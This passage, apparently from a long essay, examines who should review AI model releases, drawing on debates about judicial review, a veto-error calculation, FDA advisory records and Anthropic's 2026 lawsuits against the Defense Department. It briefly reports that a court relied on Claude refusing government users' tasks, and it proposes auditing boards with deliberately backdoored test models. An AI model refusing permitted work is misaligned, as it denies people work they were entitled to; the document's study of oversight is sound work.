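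Christopher Eisgruber, in *Democracy and Disagreement*, argues that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of constitutional self-government are. An unelected board could be one of them. If elected politicians appointed it, as they do the US Supreme Court, it would have a weaker democratic claim than a legislature but a much stronger one than the chief executive whose decision it would overrule. A board appointed by the company itself would lack that advantage and would have to rely on outcome reasons alone.

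Like the judges Waldron discusses, board members have no personal right to an equal vote, so a board's designer may choose its voting rule based on the results it produces. For instance, the rule could let two of five members delay a launch but require four to cancel it.

A panel of citizens chosen by lot would have a better answer for the patient, since she had the same chance as anyone else of sitting on it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) rank such arrangements by how much power a company gives up. At the lowest level above none, the public only advises. At the next, the public's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might handle releases this way. At higher levels, the public's decision is binding.

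Companies have so far mostly tried the advisory kind. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model, and later used one of the resulting clauses to train a product. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving beyond advice too quickly, because a company could bind itself to a poor decision by people who did not understand the issue. Citizens could sensibly decide how much extra danger hospitals should bear in the Tern case, but they would need the evaluators' help to judge how much there is.

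### Whether a legislature can bind itself

A legislature might create a safety board by statute and promise not to override its vetoes. Defenders of courts have long compared this kind of self-restraint to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out two objections Waldron makes to this comparison. First, Ulysses knew he would lose his reason, but a later legislature can disagree with an earlier one without either having lost its reason. Second, Ulysses gave his crew exact orders, whereas judges have to decide for themselves what an abstract principle requires.

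Both objections apply to safety boards, but to some more than others. A board ordered to block any model above a stated test score is like Ulysses's crew, while a board that must decide what counts as a serious risk exercises its own judgement. The Ulysses comparison fits best where legislators fear a temptation they would later regret, such as approving a popular and lucrative product just before an election. It fits badly where the public has reconsidered and decided to accept more risk. Waldron thinks a procedure that delays the decision would be enough for short bursts of panic or temptation. Such a procedure amounts to a suspensive veto.

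Kis replies that even people who are thinking clearly can have reason to bind themselves, because one procedure may be more likely than another to reach correct decisions. The argument then depends on whether the board would in fact decide better, which a legislature's promise to obey it does not ensure. Kis adds that Waldron's objections would also condemn elected assemblies, whose members use their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens. This is a good point, although voters can remove their representatives.

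An ordinary statute is also usually easier to undo than a bill of rights. Waldron rejects the suggestion that legislators accept a court's reading of a bill of rights whenever they fail to amend the bill, because amending it usually takes more than a simple majority. A simple majority could abolish a statutory safety board. But passing a law may take a year and Northmere plans to launch in ten days, so in any single case the board's veto would be final in practice unless the statute offered a quicker way to lift it.

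Waldron himself respects one argument for letting judges draw attention to problems with a law. Legislators cannot foresee every question of rights that a law will create, so citizens need a way to bring new ones to everyone's attention. He says this supports only weak-form review. The same argument supports a similar power for a safety board, which could delay a launch long enough for an accountable body to examine a danger that nobody had foreseen.

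### Disagreement about facts and about values

Waldron's argument concerns disagreements about rights, but the dispute over Tern is partly about how much the model helps attackers. That is a factual question, which more evidence would help answer. If Tern raises a beginner's chance of success from 30 to 50 per cent, a trial with about 90 volunteers in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. No trial can show how much extra danger hospitals should accept so that software firms can fix flaws sooner. On that question, an equal say matters more than expertise.

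The two dissenting evaluators think that Tern *may* give serious help, and that Northmere should wait because nobody can rule this out. These claims are easy to confuse. The first is a factual claim that the other four evaluators might even accept, while the second is a view about who should bear the consequences of not knowing.

Experts disagree widely about the facts of AI risk in general. The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, a late-2025 study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and an older poll reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting contests.

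| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | An outcome as bad as human extinction | Median about 5% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 (IDM) | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk; for 5 of 24 with practical safeguards |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median expert 62%, superforecaster 70%, member of the public 35% |
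| The panel's experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |

The events in the table range from 50 deaths to extinction, so the percentages do not contradict one another. Medians also hide the extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent. Even a reviewer who knew which expert to believe would still face a great deal of doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts across all questions, and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty.

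On their own, such figures show only what Estlund calls brute disagreement. Some of it may come from ignorance, since Field found that the experts least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least worried. That doesn't prove the more worried experts right, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to study its safety.

People who agreed completely on the probability of a catastrophe could still disagree about whether that risk was acceptable. IDM reports that many risk management frameworks call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That limit is a value judgement, so no forecast can confirm it. The company heads who estimate a higher chance and keep building are evidently using a different limit.

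### Whether a reviewer should defer to the first decision

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly objects that what the evidence supports still matters. If one friend did the sum correctly, she need not lower her confidence as much as the friend who made a mistake.

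A safety board and a company are seldom peers in this sense. Northmere's testers have spent longer with Tern, so the board has reason to move towards their view of what it can do. But the company gains from a launch, so the board should expect its mistakes to favour release and discount its view accordingly. The evaluators' four-to-two split deserves some weight, but less than if they had run six independent studies, because all six read the same results from the same 20 volunteers.

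Disputes about AI risk in general are messier than disputes over a restaurant bill. Adam Elga has argued that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate rarely regard each other as peers, because each thinks the other is also wrong about many related matters. The same could easily happen with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one group of experts who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an agent beyond control. People whose views differ that much will not agree on whose judgement has been good so far.

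A reviewer who always defers to the company adds nothing to the company's own opinion. The study that IDM describes used a better method, in which experts rated anonymously, then saw their peers' reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. A safety board could similarly record its own estimate before reading the company's conclusion, then explain any change.

Even if the two sides come to agree on the risk, they may still disagree about what to do. Suppose Northmere's chief executive thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Tern would give attackers serious help, and the board thinks the chance is 50 per cent. After discussion, both settle on 30. If the chief executive would release Tern at any risk below 40 per cent, and the board only at 20 per cent or lower, they still disagree about the launch. The board has no reason to defer to the company on where to set that limit, because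 knowing a model well does not entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people should bear.

### Why disagreement favours neither release nor delay

Both sides can use the disagreement among experts to argue their case. Northmere can argue that nobody has grounds to stop Tern because nobody has established that it is dangerous, while the dissenters can argue that Northmere should not launch it because nobody has established that it is safe. The same six opinions support both arguments because each side assumes that the other must prove its case.

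Neither waiting nor releasing Tern is neutral. Waiting would leave hospitals without Tern for another six weeks while attackers went on using the tools they already have, and Northmere cannot undo everything that follows a release. Majority voting favours neither side in advance, so the default has to come from a law on who must prove what, from how easily each choice can be reversed, and from how the harm of a missed danger compares with the harm of a false block. Disagreement about the facts can justify a pause when the pause would produce evidence, such as a larger trial of Tern, and the value of that evidence outweighs the harm of the delay.

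## How an added veto changes the rate and kind of errors

Approving a dangerous AI system and blocking a safe one rarely do equal harm, and that difference can justify adding a second reviewer whose judgment is no better than the first's. Richard Fallon made this argument about courts in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008), his reply to Waldron. He accepts for the sake of argument that judges identify rights no more reliably than legislators do, but he thinks a society should also ask which mistakes it most wants to avoid. If failing to protect a right is worse than over-protecting it, the society may do well to let either body block a law.

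### Fallon's argument and its conditions

Fallon compares an added veto to the rules for a criminal jury. In a US federal trial, all twelve jurors must agree before the court can convict, and each should vote to acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These rules produce more wrong verdicts overall than a majority vote and a lower standard of proof would, but they convict fewer innocent people. Fallon admits that the comparison is imperfect, because one juror who holds out can only prevent a verdict, and prosecutors may then try the defendant again. In practice, though, the juror's veto is often final. A study he cites found that prosecutors retried only 34 per cent of such cases.

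Fallon argues that even if two vetoes are better than one, a society has reason to stop adding them, because over-protection also does harm. Most people would rather free several guilty defendants than convict one innocent person, but they would not free thousands to avoid that one conviction. He thinks a further veto makes most sense when its holder tends to notice things that the other veto holders miss.

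His case rests on four premises. He guesses that they hold in most Western democracies, but he does not try to prove them.

1. Courts notice some violations of rights that legislatures miss, because they see how a law works on particular facts and know how earlier generations understood the right.
2. A legislature is more likely to violate fundamental rights by acting than by failing to act.
3. Some rights matter more than others, and more than the majority's general claim to govern itself.
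4. A society can design judicial review so that over-protecting rights does less harm than the review prevents.

The premise about acting and failing to act has attracted the most direct criticism. Tushnet (2010), in *How Different are Waldron's and Fallon's Core Cases for and Against Judicial Review?*, calls it a "libertarian presupposition". The premise implies that private violations of rights are less serious or less common than violations by legislation, which he questions. Fallon himself mentions the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. The court's veto denied people the protection that the law would have given them.

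This matters for AI because a launch is private conduct and a safety rule is legislation. A court that strikes down the rule removes a limit on launches, while a safety board that stops a launch imposes one. Applying Fallon's argument therefore requires deciding whether careless releases or excessive rules are the greater threat. If careless releases are, the argument supports the safety board's veto and counts against the court's.

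Fallon also says that his argument does not apply when fundamental rights are at stake on both sides, so that over-protecting one means under-protecting the other. For example, a ban on hate speech may protect a minority's equality but restrict someone else's freedom of expression. He would have a court first decide whether a case is of this kind and, if it is, either go no further or let the legislature override its ruling. The dispute over Tern looks rather similar, since either a launch or a delay could harm patients.

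Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, objects more broadly that there is no neutral standard for deciding which institution reaches better results about rights, so people can compare institutions only by how democratic their procedures are. He likes Fallon's idea of several veto points, but would give the vetoes to bodies in which citizens take part directly, not to courts as they now exist. His objection is weaker against a safety board, because some of the board's judgements concern facts, but it still holds for judgements about how much danger to accept.

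Doherty and Pevnick's *In Defense of Judicial Review* suggests that a second body may catch errors the first one missed because it has different incentives, rather than more expertise. Americans support civil liberties in the abstract but much less for groups they dislike. In one early study, about 90 per cent endorsed free speech whatever a speaker's views, but in a later survey only 43 per cent would let an anti-American Muslim give a public speech. Legislators can therefore win votes by acting against such groups, an incentive that judges appointed for life don't have. People can accept this comparison of incentives without agreeing on a theory of rights.

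A safety board whose members earn nothing from a launch has a similar advantage over the company. But it has its own incentives, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed and will rarely hear about a useful product it stopped. It may catch more dangers than the company did but also block more safe systems.

Fallon thinks good outcomes can make a procedure fair as well as useful. Hardly anyone thinks it unfair that one juror can block a conviction, given what criminal trials are for. In the same way, a veto that prevents serious violations can add to a government's legitimacy even if the people who hold it have little democratic standing. He sees no plausible objection if a legislature creates the review by majority vote and can override or abolish it the same way. A safety board set up by an ordinary statute would meet that condition.

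### A calculation

A simple formula for weighing the two kinds of error shows what Fallon's argument requires, though he doesn't offer one himself. Suppose a reviewer examines systems that developers have already cleared for release.

- *p* is the chance that a cleared system is dangerous.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous system.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer stops a safe one.
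- *L* is the loss from a dangerous release.
- *C* is the cost of a false block to everyone affected, including customers.

For each system, the veto prevents an expected loss of *p·d·L* and creates an expected cost of *(1−p)·f·C*. It pays if

*p·d·L > (1−p)·f·C*

The values here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose 1% of cleared systems are dangerous (*p* = 0.01), and the reviewer stops half of the dangerous ones (*d* = 0.5) and a fifth of the safe ones (*f* = 0.2). Of 10,000 cleared systems, the reviewer would stop 50 of the 100 dangerous ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 safe ones. That is about 40 false blocks for every dangerous system stopped, so the veto is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does at least about 40 times as much harm as a false block. If only one cleared system in 1,000 is dangerous, it would have to do at least about 400 times as much harm.

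The result therefore depends heavily on how good the developer's own decisions are. Vermeule (2011) argues in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* that, for institutions in general, a second opinion adds less when the first decision-maker is more accurate. But *p* also varies between releases. If there were a 30 per cent chance that Tern gave attackers serious help, the same reviewer's veto would be worthwhile even if *L* were slightly smaller than *C*. Reviewing every release is much harder to justify than reviewing only the few that a company's own evaluators disagree about.

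The formula also shows why a reviewer needs some skill. Suppose a reviewer blocks systems at random, so that *d* equals *f*. With *p* at 0.01, the veto does more good than harm only if *L* is more than 99 times *C*. At that ratio, banning every release would also do more good than harm, so a random veto is worth having only where nothing should be released. Frank Cross, a legal scholar whose work Fallon builds on, argued that even a "wildly incompetent court" would be useful as a backstop. Fallon rejects this claim because he thinks false blocks can do too much harm to ignore.

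The standard of review affects both *d* and *f*. Suppose a more deferential reviewer blocks systems only on clear evidence, and so stops 30 per cent of the dangerous systems and 2 per cent of the safe ones. This veto is worthwhile only if *L* exceeds about 7 times *C*. The stricter standard in the first example would stop 20 more dangerous systems in every 10,000 systems reviewed, but it would also block 1,782 more safe ones. Switching to it is worthwhile only if *L* exceeds about 89 times *C*. Fallon similarly thinks that deferential review by courts becomes more attractive if judges are no wiser than legislators.

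The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but developers may become less careful once they know that someone will check their work. If the reviewer catches half of all dangers but the developer's carelessness doubles *p*, as many dangerous systems get through as before, and some safe ones are also blocked. James Bradley Thayer raised this worry about legislatures and courts in 1893, and Fallon sets it aside by assuming that legislators take rights seriously. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* (2014) describes a long line of American critics who argued that constitutional precautions can be futile, increase overall risk or cause the harm they were meant to prevent. Hamilton was one of them, although he also expected the president's veto to make Congress more careful. A safety board could likewise make a company either more or less careful.

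### Adding a second and third reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer of the same quality examines the 50 dangerous and 7,920 safe systems that the first one let through. It stops 25 of the dangerous systems and 1,584 of the safe ones, or about 63 safe systems blocked for every dangerous one. For a third reviewer, the ratio is about 101 to one. The ratio rises because each reviewer removes a larger share of the dangerous systems than of the safe ones, so dangerous systems make up a smaller share of what the next reviewer examines.

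These figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which they probably won't. As Vermeule notes, experts with the same training tend to have the same blind spots, and asking twelve doctors instead of two does not help if all of them learned the same mistaken belief. Suppose the second reviewer catches only a fifth of the dangers that the first one missed, because both rely on the same tests. The required ratio then rises from 63 to about 158. If the two also agree more often about safe systems, so that the second blocks only a tenth of the safe systems the first approved, the ratio falls to about 79.

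The same problem can arise between the company and its first reviewer. A safety board that reruns Northmere's tests will mostly confirm Northmere's results. If the board catches only a tenth of the dangerous systems that the company cleared, and still blocks a fifth of the safe ones, *L* has to be almost 200 times *C* for its veto to be worth having.

Later reviewers may also copy earlier ones, since that is easier than forming their own conclusions. Vermeule mentions two ways to prevent this, either hiding the first opinion from the second reviewer or sharing all the information behind it. Neither corrects errors that reviewers share because of similar training. For those, he suggests including people from other professions, even if they are less accurate on average, because their mistakes may offset those of the experts. A hospital engineer who knows little about language models might therefore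 add more to a review of Tern than a seventh evaluator would. A newcomer can know too little to help, though. Vermeule also cites laboratory research on numerical estimates in which three to six opinions were usually as accurate as a larger number.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in organisations that choose between projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several units can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and worked out how large each kind of organisation should be and how much agreement a committee should require, given both kinds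 of error and the cost of evaluating projects.

Giving several reviewers a veto each creates a hierarchy. The table uses the illustrative values above, with 1 per cent of cleared systems dangerous and all reviewers independent. The last column shows the ratio of the loss *L* to *C* above which the arrangement is better than no review.

| Arrangement | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped | Ratio needed |
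|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 87.5% | 48.8% | 55 |
| Three reviewers, two must agree to block | 50% | 10.4% | 21 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to block | 25% | 4% | 16 |

Three reviewers who decide by majority catch as many dangerous systems as one reviewer and block about half as many safe ones. Giving each of the three a veto catches far more dangerous systems but blocks almost half of all safe ones. The best rule depends on how bad a dangerous release would be. If it might kill thousands of people, blocking many safe systems may be acceptable.

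In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, Levmore recommends something close to the table's last arrangement for appeal courts. One judge would review the lower court's decision, and a second would join only if the first wanted to reverse it. A safety board could work the same way, with one member reading each file and a colleague checking every proposed block. Most files would need only one reader, but on these figures the board would miss three quarters of the dangerous systems.

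Sah and Stiglitz's *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) explains that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, can decide perfectly as long as they do better than chance, and that only the cost prevents it. Suppose 100 reviewers judge independently, and a system is blocked if at least 35 of them object. If, on average, 50 would object to a dangerous system and 20 to a safe one, the group would get either kind wrong less than once in 1,000 times. No real board could find and pay 100 experts on one model whose mistakes were unrelated.

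An industry with several developers works more like a polyarchy, because a danger reaches the public if any one of them releases it. Suppose three companies build systems with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing its own. The chance that at least one system is released is then 27 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent if all three companies face a reviewer who catches half of such mistakes, and to 23 per cent if only one does. A board at a single company therefore prevents less harm than one might infer from its record of vetoes. A false block at that company may also do the public less harm, since customers can buy a similar product from a rival.

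### When the block is temporary

A temporary block usually costs less than a permanent one, but it may also prevent less. Suppose a six-week delay costs a tenth as much as cancelling a product and prevents half of the loss from a dangerous release. The ratio of 40 in the first example then falls to 8. For Tern, a delay might prevent most of the harm, because Northmere could use the time to build a stronger filter. If nobody plans to test or change the system in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm, though it may give hospitals time to prepare.

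Reviews also delay the systems they don't block. Vermeule thinks that in public institutions this delay often costs more than the review itself. If the delay costs only 1 per cent of *C* per system, the required ratio rises from 40 to 42 when one cleared system in 100 is dangerous, and from 400 to 420 when one in 1,000 is. A longer delay could easily cost more than the false blocks.

### What the record in medicine shows

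Medicine has decades of experience with several bodies reviewing the same decision. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on the evidence, but it does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, examined the public records of all 376 committee meetings in those years that included a vote. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases (roughly 62 meetings) and more lenient in one quarter (roughly 21). The agency was more likely to depart from the recommendation when the committee was divided.

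The FDA therefore mostly used its independence to say no after the committee had said yes. A committee veto would have changed the result in only about 6 per cent of these cases. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, and the study does not show who was right in the 83 or so disagreements, so it provides neither *d* nor *f*.

One of the best-known disagreements came later, over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 per cent, while the other showed no benefit. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members who voted said no, and the other was uncertain.

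The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It relied on evidence that aducanumab removed amyloid plaques from the brain, an effect it considered reasonably likely to help patients, and required Biogen to run another trial. Three members of the committee resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen during the review. Working that closely with a company can lead a reviewer to overlook the same problems the company does.

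The committee could not stop the approval, but other bodies limited its effect. The European Union's medicines regulator recommended against the drug. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans, decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Few people took it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the further trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It is still unclear whether aducanumab works, and therefore whether the mistake was stopping the first two trials or approving the drug.

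Independent monitoring committees review medical trials while they are running. They can see how patients in each group are doing when the researchers and the company normally cannot, and they can recommend stopping early, but the sponsor makes the final decision. In 1989, such a committee caught a danger that most specialists had missed. It recommended stopping part of a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors already prescribed the drugs widely because they believed the drugs saved lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

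Stopping early has a drawback, however, because the evidence is still incomplete. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 similar trials that did not. The trials that stopped early exaggerated the benefit. On average, their relative risk (the patients' risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times that of the other trials. With that degree of exaggeration, a treatment that really cut deaths by 20 per cent would appear to cut them by about 43 per cent. A committee that looks at the results repeatedly has several chances to be misled by random variation, which can make a treatment look either better or more harmful than it is. Committees reduce this risk by fixing in advance how strong the evidence must be at each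 look, and by requiring much stronger evidence early on.

### What carries over to AI

Some of these practices would work for AI with little change. A company could release a system to a small group of customers first, let an independent committee watch for signs of misuse, and agree beforehand on what would stop a wider release. The committee should see the raw results, as trial monitors do. Judging by the FDA's record, a regulator will often reject a favourable recommendation, so it can be useful to have both an advisory board and a regulator with stopping power examine the same system.

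Drugs and AI systems differ most in how evidence about them accumulates. A drug trial compares deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among similar patients who did not. Once Tern is public, there will be no comparable world without it, and much of the harm may be untraceable. Unlike diseases, attackers deliberately look for new ways around a filter. A company may also replace its model within months, so results from the old one may not apply to the new one.

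If a board permanently blocks a system, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Mistaken blocks therefore leave almost no evidence, and a board that blocks many safe systems can look as careful as one that blocks only dangerous ones. A temporary block followed by a limited release would produce some evidence, at least about the systems that are eventually released.

Researchers could estimate *d* and *f* by giving a safety board a mixture of harmless models and models in which they had deliberately hidden dangerous abilities, then counting how many of each the board stopped. With about 100 dangerous models, they could estimate the board's detection rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The result would apply only to the kinds of danger the researchers had thought of.

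Estimating *p* would take longer. Even if investigators could trace every serious harm to its source, 300 releases in a row without one would show only that *p* was probably below 1 per cent. That record could not distinguish a *p* of 1 per cent from a *p* of 0.1 per cent, yet on the illustrative figures above, a veto over every release needs a ratio of about 40 in the first case and about 400 in the second.

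## What courts can overturn and on what grounds

A court can overturn a decision about an AI system only if somebody sues and the decision is unlawful. Judges cannot stop a release merely because they think it is unwise. Most of the law on when courts may intervene concerns government decisions, so much depends on whether the government has done anything a court can review.

### Challenges to statutes

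A US court can refuse to apply a statute that violates the Constitution, which is the strong-form review that Waldron argues against. A court can also block a state law because it conflicts with a federal one. That ruling is less final, since Congress can change the federal law.

Free speech is the most obvious ground for challenging AI laws, many of which require companies to publish information. If a law restricts speech based on its content, the state usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. Courts are more lenient with laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products.

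Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose what is in their training data. The court refused an injunction, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has urged the appeals court to uphold that refusal. The law is about transparency rather than safety. As of late November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a challenge to a statute aimed at catastrophic risks, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

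### Who can challenge a rule or an order, and when

Agency rules and orders are easier to challenge than statutes because the challenger does not have to show a constitutional violation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court must set aside an agency's action if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure, or acted in a way that was "arbitrary, capricious" or "an abuse of discretion".

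The person suing must show that the action has harmed them or soon will, and that a ruling would help. Northmere could easily show this if the regulator suspended Tern. Somebody who fears a product the regulator has allowed will find it much harder. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe or use the drug, and the Supreme Court unanimously found their accounts of how it might harm them too speculative. A hospital patient who feared an attack by somebody using Tern would have the same problem. She could show harm after an attack, but a ruling would then come too late to prevent it.

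The agency's decision must also be final and have legal consequences. A letter telling Northmere that the regulator is worried about Tern would probably not qualify. Deadlines range from 60 days under some statutes to six years for most challenges to federal agencies.

### How wrong an agency has to be

The standard of review for an agency's judgement comes from a 1983 case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. A federal agency had withdrawn a rule that would have required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected most manufacturers to choose the belts and many drivers to detach them. The Supreme Court found that the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags, and sent the matter back for it to reconsider.

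Under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. A court applying this test to an order suspending Tern would ask whether the regulator had considered the way around the filter, the weakness of the trial and what hospitals would lose by waiting, not whether Tern was dangerous. With the evaluators split four to two, the court would probably uphold either a suspension or a refusal to suspend if the regulator had explained it properly. This kind of review therefore leaves the choice with the official who made it when people reasonably disagree.

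Judges give agencies less leeway on what a statute means. For 40 years they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now work out the best reading themselves. They still defer to agencies on facts. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Judges then decide only how far that discretion extends.

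Northmere's regulator may suspend a release that poses a "serious risk". Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted any sensible definition of "serious" from the regulator. Now a judge might define it, unless the statute clearly leaves that to the regulator. Judges would then be deciding how much danger is acceptable, which no voter chose them to do, although the legislature could overrule them by amending the statute.

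Judges normally consider only the evidence in the file that the agency had when it decided. They do not test the model, and they usually ignore reasons that officials think of afterwards.

### Anthropic's two suits

In 2026 Anthropic sued the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, in two courts at once. The department had been using Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the department's position in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*: the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

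On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then made formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its petition that challenges under one statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, but that a challenge under the other had to go to a district court.

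| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Anthropic sued | 9 March | 9 March |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: government's measures blocked | 8 April: request to suspend the designation refused |
| Final ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
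| Position in November 2026 | Designation set aside, permanent injunction | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin first had to decide whether Hegseth's ban on contractors was a final decision, since he had announced it in a social media post. The government argued that he could not have meant it literally, because he had no power to issue such a ban. Lin replied that review would be pointless if officials could escape it by exceeding their powers.

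Lin then found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. In her view, this covers secret acts such as hacking, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, but she saw no evidence that the company would sabotage its own product.

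Lin criticised the procedure just as severely. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official, and Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The statute required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that it should have let the company respond before acting.

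The D.C. Circuit interpreted the other statute more broadly. According to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The majority also relied on Claude's refusals of tasks from government users. Lin had given little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

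MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, rejected the constitutional claims. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and that the ruling would let the Pentagon threaten any contractor that rejected its demands.

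Both readings could be correct, since the two statutes are worded differently. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events. Four judges considered whether a supplier's open restrictions could make it a supply-chain risk, and they split two to two. Judges evidently disagree as legislators do, and the result depended partly on which judges heard the case.

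The rulings also differ in their practical effects. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises military contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding, regardless of Lin's ruling in California. That ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider boycott and from most of the agencies that had carried out the president's instruction.

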